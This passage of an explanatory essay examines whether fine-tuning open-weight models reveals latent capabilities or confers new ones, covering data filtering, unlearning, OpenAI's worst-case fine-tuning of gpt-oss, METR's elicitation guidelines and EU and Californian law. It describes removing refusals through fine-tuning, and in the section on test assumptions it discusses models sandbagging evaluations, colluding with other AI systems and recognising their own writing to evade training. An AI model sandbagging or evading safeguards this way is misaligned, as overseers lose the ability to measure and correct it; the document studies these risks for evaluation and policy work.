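The filtered models might have scored lower only because the filter had also removed practice with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained filtered and unfiltered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both improved by only about 2 percentage points and the gap remained, so the filtered models probably lacked the knowledge.

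O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that unwanted material no longer produces its usual activations. The two methods worked about equally well before fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained the unwanted knowledge, while the filtered models did not improve.

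This is unusually clear evidence for the distinction between revealing and conferring. If the articles had taught the biology, the filtered models should have learned it too, but they didn't. The circuit-broken models must therefore have kept it, and the training only undid whatever stopped them from using it.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models directly on text about the removed subject. Filtering slowed the models' learning of the capability but did not prevent it. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Such safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But 300 million tokens is less than 0.1% of the 550 billion used to pretrain these models, and O'Brien and colleagues say it is not very much in absolute terms.

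O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard to answer unaided but easy with the summary of the right scientific paper. When the summary was in the prompt, the filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to read a passage and use it. The circuit-broken models still stored the facts, but they often could not use information even when it was in the prompt. No model resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the summaries.

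Filtering may work less well for propensities than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another project, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and a prompt full of examples got it to comply more easily than the unfiltered one. The researchers suspect that filtering keeps out precise knowledge because only a few documents contain it, whereas a model can pick up a style or a willingness to comply from very little data. Their own models were much weaker than commercial ones, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

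### How thoroughly developers can filter

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, now filter some of their pretraining data, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues note that none of the developers they reviewed had described precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. When a model from one of these companies fails a test, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it never learned the material or the developer suppressed it afterwards.

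Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A filter that removes whole documents would either leave such phrases in or discard a great deal of English. Clara's model, with no French at all in its data, is therefore harder to build than it sounds.

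Rathi, who works at Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaced them. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how much fine-tuning the largest models needed, compared with one that had unlearned medicine through RMU:

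| How the model came to lack medicine | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 |
| Reading medical tokens without learning to predict them | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens with a marker | 13 |

Filtering whole documents gave only a small advantage over unlearning here, far less than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two experiments differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and measure of success, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But the last row suggests that the advantage depends heavily on how thorough the filter is. A model that still reads scattered medical phrases after filtering is partly like Ben and partly like Clara.

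### Identical answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that a model can store something its behaviour does not show, in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. Judged only by the model's behaviour, this is about as good as unlearning can get.

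When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean, the one that had once known Korean learned it much faster. They got the same result with models that had learned arithmetic and then copied a model that had never learned to multiply or divide.

They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the same English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it copied. The formerly bilingual model therefore learned faster because of its old weights, not because it had been trained to copy outputs.

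Lee and colleagues turned this into a way to improve unlearning. They first suppress the capability, then mix random noise into the weights and train the damaged model to copy its undamaged version. The new weights are

(1 − α) × old weights + α × β × noise,

where β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0, nothing changes, and with α at 1, none of the old weights remain. More noise made relearning slower but cost more computing to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing. Between these extremes, α gives a whole range of models that keep less and less of what they once knew.

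### What relearning speed shows

Many researchers take fast relearning as a sign that unlearning failed. Deeb and Roger object that the speed means little without a baseline. A model could relearn quickly because it has related knowledge, which could also explain fast learning from a small dataset.

Comparing an unlearned model with a filtered one answers much of this objection, because both keep the related knowledge. In the language experiment, both models knew English, so English cannot explain why one learned Korean faster. But the formerly bilingual model may have kept only fragments of Korean, such as common word endings, and quickly rebuilt the rest. Its speed shows that it had kept something useful, but doesn't show that it could still have spoken Korean with the right prompt. Held-out facts are better evidence of that, because a model cannot rebuild them from fragments.

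Slow relearning doesn't prove that a capability was removed, either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on text that used only some of its rules. The longer this second training lasted, the longer they took to relearn the missing rules. For the simplest level of the grammar, relearning took longer than learning the rules from random weights, because the network first had to undo the suppression. Excess description length is ambiguous for the same reason. If unlearning has made a model confidently wrong, the first right answers take many bits to encode, and the measure counts those bits as information learned.

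The shape of the learning curve can help show whether fine-tuning uncovers a capability or adds one. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model started out much worse than the filtered models at predicting medical text, then improved steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. One would expect a sudden improvement if training mostly removes an obstacle.

A developer can also make a model slower to learn a subject than a model that never saw it. *DETER* (2026) reports that filtering out a subject and also actively suppressing it during pretraining more than doubled resistance to later fine-tuning, compared with filtering alone. This added resistance seems a poor measure of how much less the model knew, because learning speed depends both on what a model has stored and on how easily its weights can change in the required direction.

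Results can reverse from one dataset to another. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with generators retrained without the unwanted pictures. With handwritten digits, the unlearned models were all slower than the retrained ones to produce the forgotten class again, but with photographs of celebrities they were all faster. In language models, *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports one unlearning method whose results stayed close, throughout retraining, to those of a model that had never been trained on the data. Successful removal should produce this pattern, but the test covers only one retraining procedure.

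### Skills a model can work out again

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their design does not cover skills such as programming, whose parts are seldom independent. A capable model may also reinvent a skill it has lost. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests three models after unlearning each of 20 well-known algorithms. Between them, the models recovered 11 of the algorithms without hints. The answers alone cannot show whether the models used traces that unlearning left behind or worked the method out afresh. More detailed hints led to more recoveries, and with some hints the unlearned models succeeded where the original models had almost always failed. In those cases, the hint must have supplied something that the original models did not have or could not readily use.

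## How do developers and lawmakers treat what open weights can be fine-tuned to do?

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so testing only the released version can miss what the model could do after others fine-tune it. Some developers fine-tune their own models before release to see how dangerous they could become. Lawmakers have tried to settle when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it.

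### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a nearly finished version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

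They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 practice hacking challenges.

They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High" capability. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model did slightly better than o3 on one and worse on the rest. On tests run with an outside organisation, SecureBio, the two did about equally well. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning produced no clear improvement, and the model still did worse than o3.

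OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions the company considered in deciding whether to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability. OpenAI tried this itself, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

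OpenAI can answer both questions without knowing whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or conferred one, and the results mix the two. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts. Much of that gain must have come from removing refusals, which reveals what the model could already do. The browser supplied information from outside the model. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. These changes made little difference on the hacking tests, because the original model never refused them and browsing seldom helped. The model mostly failed through general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon.

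The test was also better at revealing capabilities than at conferring knowledge. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the missing documents than by reinforcement learning, but they did not try this. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced, and found gpt-oss at no clear disadvantage. Halving some of the data may be too weak a measure. The stricter filter O'Brien and colleagues used did leave a gap in their models' knowledge.

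OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models in the comparison, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which strengthens the finding that its release added little. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases that each add little could still bring open models to a dangerous level. A developer therefore also has to consider a model's absolute capability.

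### What company policies count

Several large developers have published safety policies that describe how they test for dangerous capabilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's policy aims to measure what its assumed attacker could get out of a model, and gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test this when the company plans to publish the weights. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later achieve.

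Microsoft's policy includes fine-tuning a model on the capability being tested, with resources matched to those of the attackers Microsoft has in mind. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, also lists fine-tuning. The passage that METR quotes from Google DeepMind refers more generally to "scaffolding and other augmentations". Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps.

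The version of its policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026 required assessments to include at least basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. It also called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, so a model could need retesting even if its weights had not changed.

These policies set the limit on elicitation at what an attacker's budget would allow, which is one way to avoid counting every network as capable of everything. A dangerous skill counts if an attacker could teach it to the model within that budget, whether or not the model had any of it before.

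Outsiders cannot tell from a testing policy how much testing took place. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies sometimes have versions of their models specialised for a particular field and do not seem to test them for danger. A reader of the post objected that the most capable version often does not exist yet when the model is released.

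Wallace and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released models refused unsafe requests. Comparing a new model with other models is more informative than refusal rates. Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026. The model card hosted by NVIDIA lists its scores on six biology and chemistry tests beside those of three other open models. Muse Glimmer scored below one of them, Kimi K3, on all six. Such scores help answer OpenAI's second question, but they don't measure how much fine-tuning would add.

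### Allowing for what the evaluator missed

No evaluator can try everything, so METR proposed a way to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would achieve. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) sorts a model's failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fixes the problem or counts the attempt as a success |
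| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Lets the failure stand, after trying to fix such failures on practice tasks |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of time | Either fixes it, or works on it in practice and then lets it stand |

METR's guidelines come closest, of the rules considered here, to separating revealing a capability from conferring one. If a small amount of training or a simple correction removes a failure, and the same correction works on nearly every task, METR infers that the model did not really lack the capability. But the guidelines also let an evaluator give the model a few generally useful facts, such as today's date or how a tool works, though not facts that help with only one task. Strictly speaking, supplying these facts gives the model something it lacked.

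METR calls these categories informed guesses and had not tested whether failures divide this way. It suggests checking the whole procedure on a password-locked model, where the evaluator knows which capabilities are hidden.

The evaluator then adds a margin for improvements that nobody has found yet. In an example protocol, METR (2024) arranges tasks in levels, each containing tasks that take people about four times as long as those in the level below. A model's score L converts into a length of task, in hours:

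H = 4^L / 60.

A model that scores 3 has a value of about 1.1 hours. If the evaluator thinks better elicitation could add half a level, the adjusted score is 3.5, or about 2.1 hours, and the evaluator compares that figure with the safety threshold. The protocol doesn't fix the size of the margin, but it says that a decision to publish weights must allow for the fine-tuning others might do.

To find out how large the margin should be, METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. The base model, with a simple scaffold, succeeded on 5%, and OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%. METR's own improvements to the prompts, tools and choice of actions raised it to 38%, though this further gain could have been due to chance. A base model would therefore need a very large margin, while a small one might be enough for a well-trained model. OpenAI's cybersecurity results fit this pattern, since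 gpt-oss had already been trained extensively and gained little from more training.

But METR's estimate could be too low, because OpenAI's service allowed only limited supervised fine-tuning. It could also be too high, because METR spent only a day or two prompting the base model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats how well elicitation works as an empirical question. For example, fine-tuning a model to imitate people may not bring out its full ability if the model would do better with a strategy that no person would use.

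Another way to leave a margin is to lower the standard for success. Barnes, METR's founder, describes a method that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least 10% of the time, with about $1,000 of computing per task. A low threshold makes sense if somebody may train the model further, because reinforcement learning can often turn an occasional success into a reliable one.

### The European compute threshold

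The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who counts as a provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a person who modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

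Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computing required is six operations per parameter for each token, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations in total. A third of this is 9.6 × 10²³. If somebody then fine-tunes all the weights, each token costs the same as in pretraining, so the modifier reaches the threshold after 5 trillion tokens. Here are three things the modifier might do:

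| Further training | Tokens | Share of original compute | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 817 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens, read ten times | 41 million | 0.0003% | No |
| Text on a subject missing from pretraining | 10 billion | 0.07% | No |
| More general web text, much like the original data | 6 trillion | 40% | Yes |

The first is about the size of the LIMO dataset, which greatly improved a model's mathematics, probably in large part because of what the model had already learned. The second uses over thirty times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models, so it might well give the model a body of knowledge it never had. The third might change the model very little, but it is the only one that makes the modifier a provider under the compute test.

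The threshold therefore does not distinguish revealing a capability from conferring one, and it does not closely track how much a model's abilities have changed. The underlying legal test is more relevant because it depends on whether there has been a significant change in capabilities. But anyone applying it would still have to decide whether a capability the original model never showed counts as one it already had, because if it does, bringing it out would not change the model's capabilities.

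It is not entirely clear how strictly the compute threshold determines when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens specifically when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law blog Technology's Legal Edge says the decision is made case by case, with the threshold as a presumption. It adds that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

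A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original compute must use a fixed figure. Freshfields gives this as a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (roughly, the most powerful ones) and a third of 10²³ for others. If the example model is in the second group and its developer keeps the training details secret, the threshold falls from 5 trillion tokens to about 174 billion, although the model and the fine-tuning are the same. An earlier draft set an even lower threshold, which Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* gives as around 3 × 10²¹ operations, or about 16 billion tokens here.

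For the European Commission, whether further training creates a new model also depends on who does it. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that training by the original provider never does, however much computing it takes, while the same training by an outsider can. Harding and Sharadin would say that both produce a new model, but the Commission is dividing up responsibilities, which doesn't require a theory of what a model is.

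A modifier who crosses the threshold usually has to document only the modification. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that come with that risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Below the threshold, the original developer is mainly responsible for anticipating fine-tuning. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to eliciting a model's capabilities with methods that are at least state of the art, including fine-tuning. This passage, which METR quotes in its comparison of company policies, is meant to keep testers from underestimating a model. It does not specify how much a tester may teach the model before the result no longer describes the original.

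### California's attempts

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of very large models to consider what others might do with them. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a March 2024 version of the bill counted as a "hazardous capability" one that would "not manifest but for fine tuning" and other modifications by outside experts.

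The word "manifest" suggests a capability that is already there, as in the philosophy of dispositions. But the definition set no limit on the training, so by itself it could have covered almost anything a network can learn. A further condition narrowed it by requiring that the harm be significantly harder to cause without access to the model. This condition works much like comparing a model with an untrained network.

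According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, that version placed no duties on developers for models they built from another company's model. If somebody started from Meta's Llama 3, Meta remained responsible for safety.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August, divided responsibility by computing power and money. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Because the compute threshold was fixed, it was 30% of the original compute for a model just over the 10²⁶ limit, close to the European third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much.

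The bill apparently meant that a model fine-tuned for less than $10 million would count as a "derivative" that the original developer had to take into account. (Read literally, the poorly worded clause covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all of them.) The developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, including added tools and the removal of safeguards. The attacker that OpenAI imagined, with a budget in the millions, would have stayed below the $10 million line. The original developer of a covered model would therefore have had to anticipate such an attacker's modifications, whether they removed refusals or taught the model something new.

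The bill also excluded harm caused by information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed. These exceptions depend on what difference the model made to the harm, and a model with none of the dangerous skill before fine-tuning could still make a large difference by being easy to teach.

California's later law, SB 53, is in force and relies more on disclosure. METR's extracts show that it requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, such as contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. While the law was still a bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments that would define a large developer by its computing power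 and also by its revenue, which measures the company rather than the model. METR's section on elicitation quotes Europe's Code of Practice but nothing from SB 53, so how hard a Californian developer tries to fine-tune its model before release seems to depend largely on the framework it writes for itself.

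## Does the distinction matter for the risk from open weights?

Neither OpenAI's worst-case test nor the European compute threshold depends on whether a capability was already in the weights. One could argue that the risk doesn't depend on it either. Somebody who downloads a model to do harm cares only about what success costs in money, data and skill. For a harmful result X, a model M lowers that cost by

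C₀(X) − C(X, M),

where C₀(X) is the cost of the cheapest way to achieve X without the model, and C(X, M) is the cost of the cheapest way with it. It makes no difference to the formula whether the attacker paid to reveal a capability or to confer one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring the same kind of reduction in bits of program length.

The risk depends on how many people can afford the new price, as well as on the size of the saving. A model that cuts the cost of an attack from $10 million to $9.9 million saves the attacker $100,000, and so does one that cuts it from $100,100 to $100. The second model adds far more potential attackers, because nearly everybody can afford $100, while hardly anyone who couldn't afford $10 million can afford $9.9 million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar point about percentages: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks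 is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define *marginal risk* as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. To estimate it, they ask who might misuse the model and how, what risk and defences exist without it, what evidence there is that it adds risk, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They checked seven studies of misuse against these questions and found six incomplete.

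Kapoor and colleagues give the example of people using open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. They judged the marginal risk considerable, partly because users can fine-tune these models to depict a specific person. A model trained without any pictures of a private individual can't depict that individual, so the likeness must come from the fine-tuning photographs. Fine-tuning therefore confers this capability, and the harm is just as real as if the model could already depict the person.

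Their other example was software that finds security flaws automatically, for which, in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research organisation's findings, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. This gives a value for C(X, M), but working out the marginal risk also requires knowing what the same attacks would have cost without the model.

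Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Neither argument depends on whether a model already has a capability or has to be taught it.

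### Two models that cost the same to misuse

Suppose Model A learned a dangerous skill in pretraining but does not show it under any known prompt. Training it on $100 worth of harmless examples makes it show the skill. Model B never learned the skill, but anyone can download a dataset that teaches it for $100. After training, the two models are equally good at it, so an attacker choosing between them today has no reason to prefer either.

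Misusing either model costs $100, but the marginal risk may differ. B's dataset is itself a hazard, because attackers could also use it to train other models of similar ability. If a third open model could learn the skill from it for $120, publishing B saves the attacker only $20. But if no other model has A's latent skill and every other way of doing the harm costs $1 million, publishing A saves the attacker $999,900.

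The models also differ in whether anyone could have kept the training data from the attacker. If ordinary text is enough to unlock A, nobody can withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, restored suppressed biological knowledge by training on Wikipedia articles. The dataset for B could have stayed private, but that protection ends once somebody publishes it, because a dataset is as easy to copy as weights.

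The cost of misusing A could also fall suddenly from $100 to almost nothing if somebody found a prompt that worked. The cost for B could fall in this way only if the necessary information fitted into a prompt and the model could use it there. This difference may disappear, though, once somebody has trained both models successfully. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skilled team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users to run. Once trained copies of A and B have been published, everybody else pays only for the download and the hardware.

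Finally, the two developers might have learned different things from testing before release. B's developer could have discovered the danger for $100 if the dataset was already public, and A's developer could have done so for the same amount with the right examples. But suppose somebody published the dataset a year after B's release, and assembling it earlier would have cost $2 million. No test of B before release could have shown that the cost would later fall to $100. A better test of A could have shown the $100 cost, because it was that low from the start.

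### Low barriers that nobody knows about

Donoway and colleagues describe the barrier to using a capability as higher and more predictable when the model must learn it than when it is latent. The predictability matters as much as the height. In an earlier example, an evaluator thought there was a 50% chance that a model had a latent capability, then lowered this to 17% after failing to bring it out by fine-tuning. Suppose that misusing the model would cost $100 if the capability is latent and $1 million if the model has to learn it. At 17%, the expected cost is about $830,000.

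A second model that would certainly cost $830,000 to misuse has the same average cost as the first, but can carry a much lower risk. If 10,000 malicious people can spend $100, five can spend $830,000 and four can spend $1 million, then five people can do harm with the second model. With the first, the expected number is 0.17 × 10,000 + 0.83 × 4, or about 1,700. Almost all of that comes from the 17% chance that misuse costs only $100.

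Somebody who cares only about what misuse costs an attacker can accept all this. In the example, knowing whether the capability was latent helps a tester estimate that cost, but a tester who already knew the cost would learn nothing more about the present danger. Latency is also imperfect evidence of cost, because even a difficult skill becomes cheap to teach once somebody has published good data. An attacker may then be able to download everything the model has to learn for free.

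The stronger practical argument is that conferring a capability requires something extra, which gives other people another chance to prevent the harm. Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop the spread of general image models, many of which can run on a phone or laptop. But they think authorities can and should crack down on the distribution of versions tailored to make sexual images. If the general models could already make such images of anyone, there would be no separate versions to target.

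Tse and colleagues recommend filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data because nobody can "reactivate" a capability that a model never learned. But somebody could still teach the model that capability or put the missing information in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Filtering therefore protects best when that information is hard to get elsewhere.

These chances matter more for open weights because a developer cannot take back a release. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can ask hosting sites to stop distributing a model, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. If somebody discovers a cheap way to unlock a closed model, its developer can block the method or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes weights has to consider how low the cost of unlocking the model could fall while the harm remains possible, not just the cost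 on release day.

Developers can allow more time to look for latent capabilities by delaying the release of the full weights, which is irreversible. According to a framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.AI co-wrote, Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay helps with a model like A because more testers have time to find the skill, but it helps less with one like B if the dangerous dataset appears only later.

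### What a test has to assume

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, which affect whether a tester needs to separate revealing from conferring. One is to find out how dangerous people could make a model, so testers can teach it anything attackers could. The other is to find out how dangerously the model might behave in use, when it meets situations that bring out abilities it did not show in tests. For that purpose, a test that confers a new skill can exaggerate the danger.

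The second purpose requires assumptions about how training generalises. The main worry is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If developers fine-tune a model on one set of dangerous tasks and test it on another, trusting the result requires two assumptions. The first is that a model that would sandbag on the test tasks would also sandbag on the training tasks. The second is that training penalises sandbagging and removes it from both sets.

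Redwood gives an example with ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. One of the test tasks is colluding with another AI system. If the model sandbags only on that task, training on the first five does nothing to discourage this. With an unlimited supply of random tasks, some about collusion would end up in the training set, but ten is too few to rely on this.

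Making the training and test tasks more alike may instead teach the model the skill being tested. Redwood's post gives the example of a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the date 2024, and suggests that even GPT-2 could probably learn it. Developers can avoid teaching the behaviour by making the tasks less alike, but then the model may still sandbag on the test.

Even training on similar tasks may not stop a model from sandbagging if it learns from answers that people wrote. The model continues someone else's text in training but its own text in the test. If it can recognise its own writing, it could imitate the good answers in training and still sandbag in the test. Reinforcement learning avoids this difference because the model writes the training answers itself.

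A developer assessing the misuse of open weights can avoid part of this problem by training the model on the tasks it fears, since an attacker could do the same. It still has to assume that its testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Redwood considers this plausible for a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, as long as conditions stay fixed. But it doubts that any such team could stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community", whose later methods might make a published model much more dangerous. A developer can repeat the test as methods improve, but the result will come too late for weights it has already published.

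### Comparing with models people already have

If a developer must count everything that fine-tuning could add, every capable open model may seem too dangerous to publish. This is a practical version of the argument that every sufficiently large network has every capability. The usual answer is to count only what the new model adds to the models already available. In the cost formula, C₀ then becomes the cost of doing the harm with the best existing alternative. The fact that a model can be trained to do harm does not count against it if attackers could train another model just as cheaply. Tse and colleagues likewise say that a model adds little risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply elsewhere.

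A fair comparison gives both models the same fine-tuning, which OpenAI did not do when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. It must also account for access. A closed model may be more capable than any open one, but it is a poor alternative for an attacker if the company detects the misuse and closes the account. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such safeguards work.

Open models are now only months behind closed ones. Epoch AI (May 2026) compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open models were four months behind on average, if an open model counts as having caught up once the difference between its score and the closed model's is no longer statistically significant. If it must score strictly higher, the gap was six months. Epoch AI thinks even six months may understate the gap, since open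 models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not release all their best models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar figures for hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before it. A run of this attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

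The gap was still large in other tests. The American testing centre CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model at its release. According to The Decoder, a joint British and American evaluation found that a newer open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

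These figures describe the models roughly as their developers released them. AISI says it made no special effort to elicit more capability from the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated their maximum. Attackers who fine-tune an open model might close more of the gap. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, because a skill that a closed model shows today may be available without safeguards a few months later.

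The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss seemed to add little in biology. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best models on one test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the same results look much more worrying when compared with a world without such models.

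*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies use these baselines inconsistently. If each developer compares its model only with the latest ones, many small increases in risk can add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, and each new open model makes it 10% cheaper. No single release looks alarming, but after 22 of them the attack costs less than $100,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects specifically to judging open-weight releases against earlier ones, which it calls a slippery slope.

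Competition can make the problem worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if one company lowers its safeguards, many others may follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if companies also take into account the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Developers and governments therefore need both baselines. Comparing a model with current ones shows whether withholding it would make much difference, while comparing it with a fixed point, such as the technology of 2023, shows how dangerous the situation has become. If the situation is dangerous but withholding one more model would achieve little, society has to rely more on defences or on an agreement that covers many developers.

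Comparing a model with existing ones answers the charge in principle, but the measurements are still poor. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it remains unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues add that marginal risk alone cannot settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of release and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

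### Who is responsible

Even if A and B are equally easy to misuse, different people may be to blame for the harm. Whoever deliberately trains and misuses either model is responsible. The developer's responsibility is harder to determine, and Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that there were no established norms for dividing responsibility for safety between the developers and users of open models.

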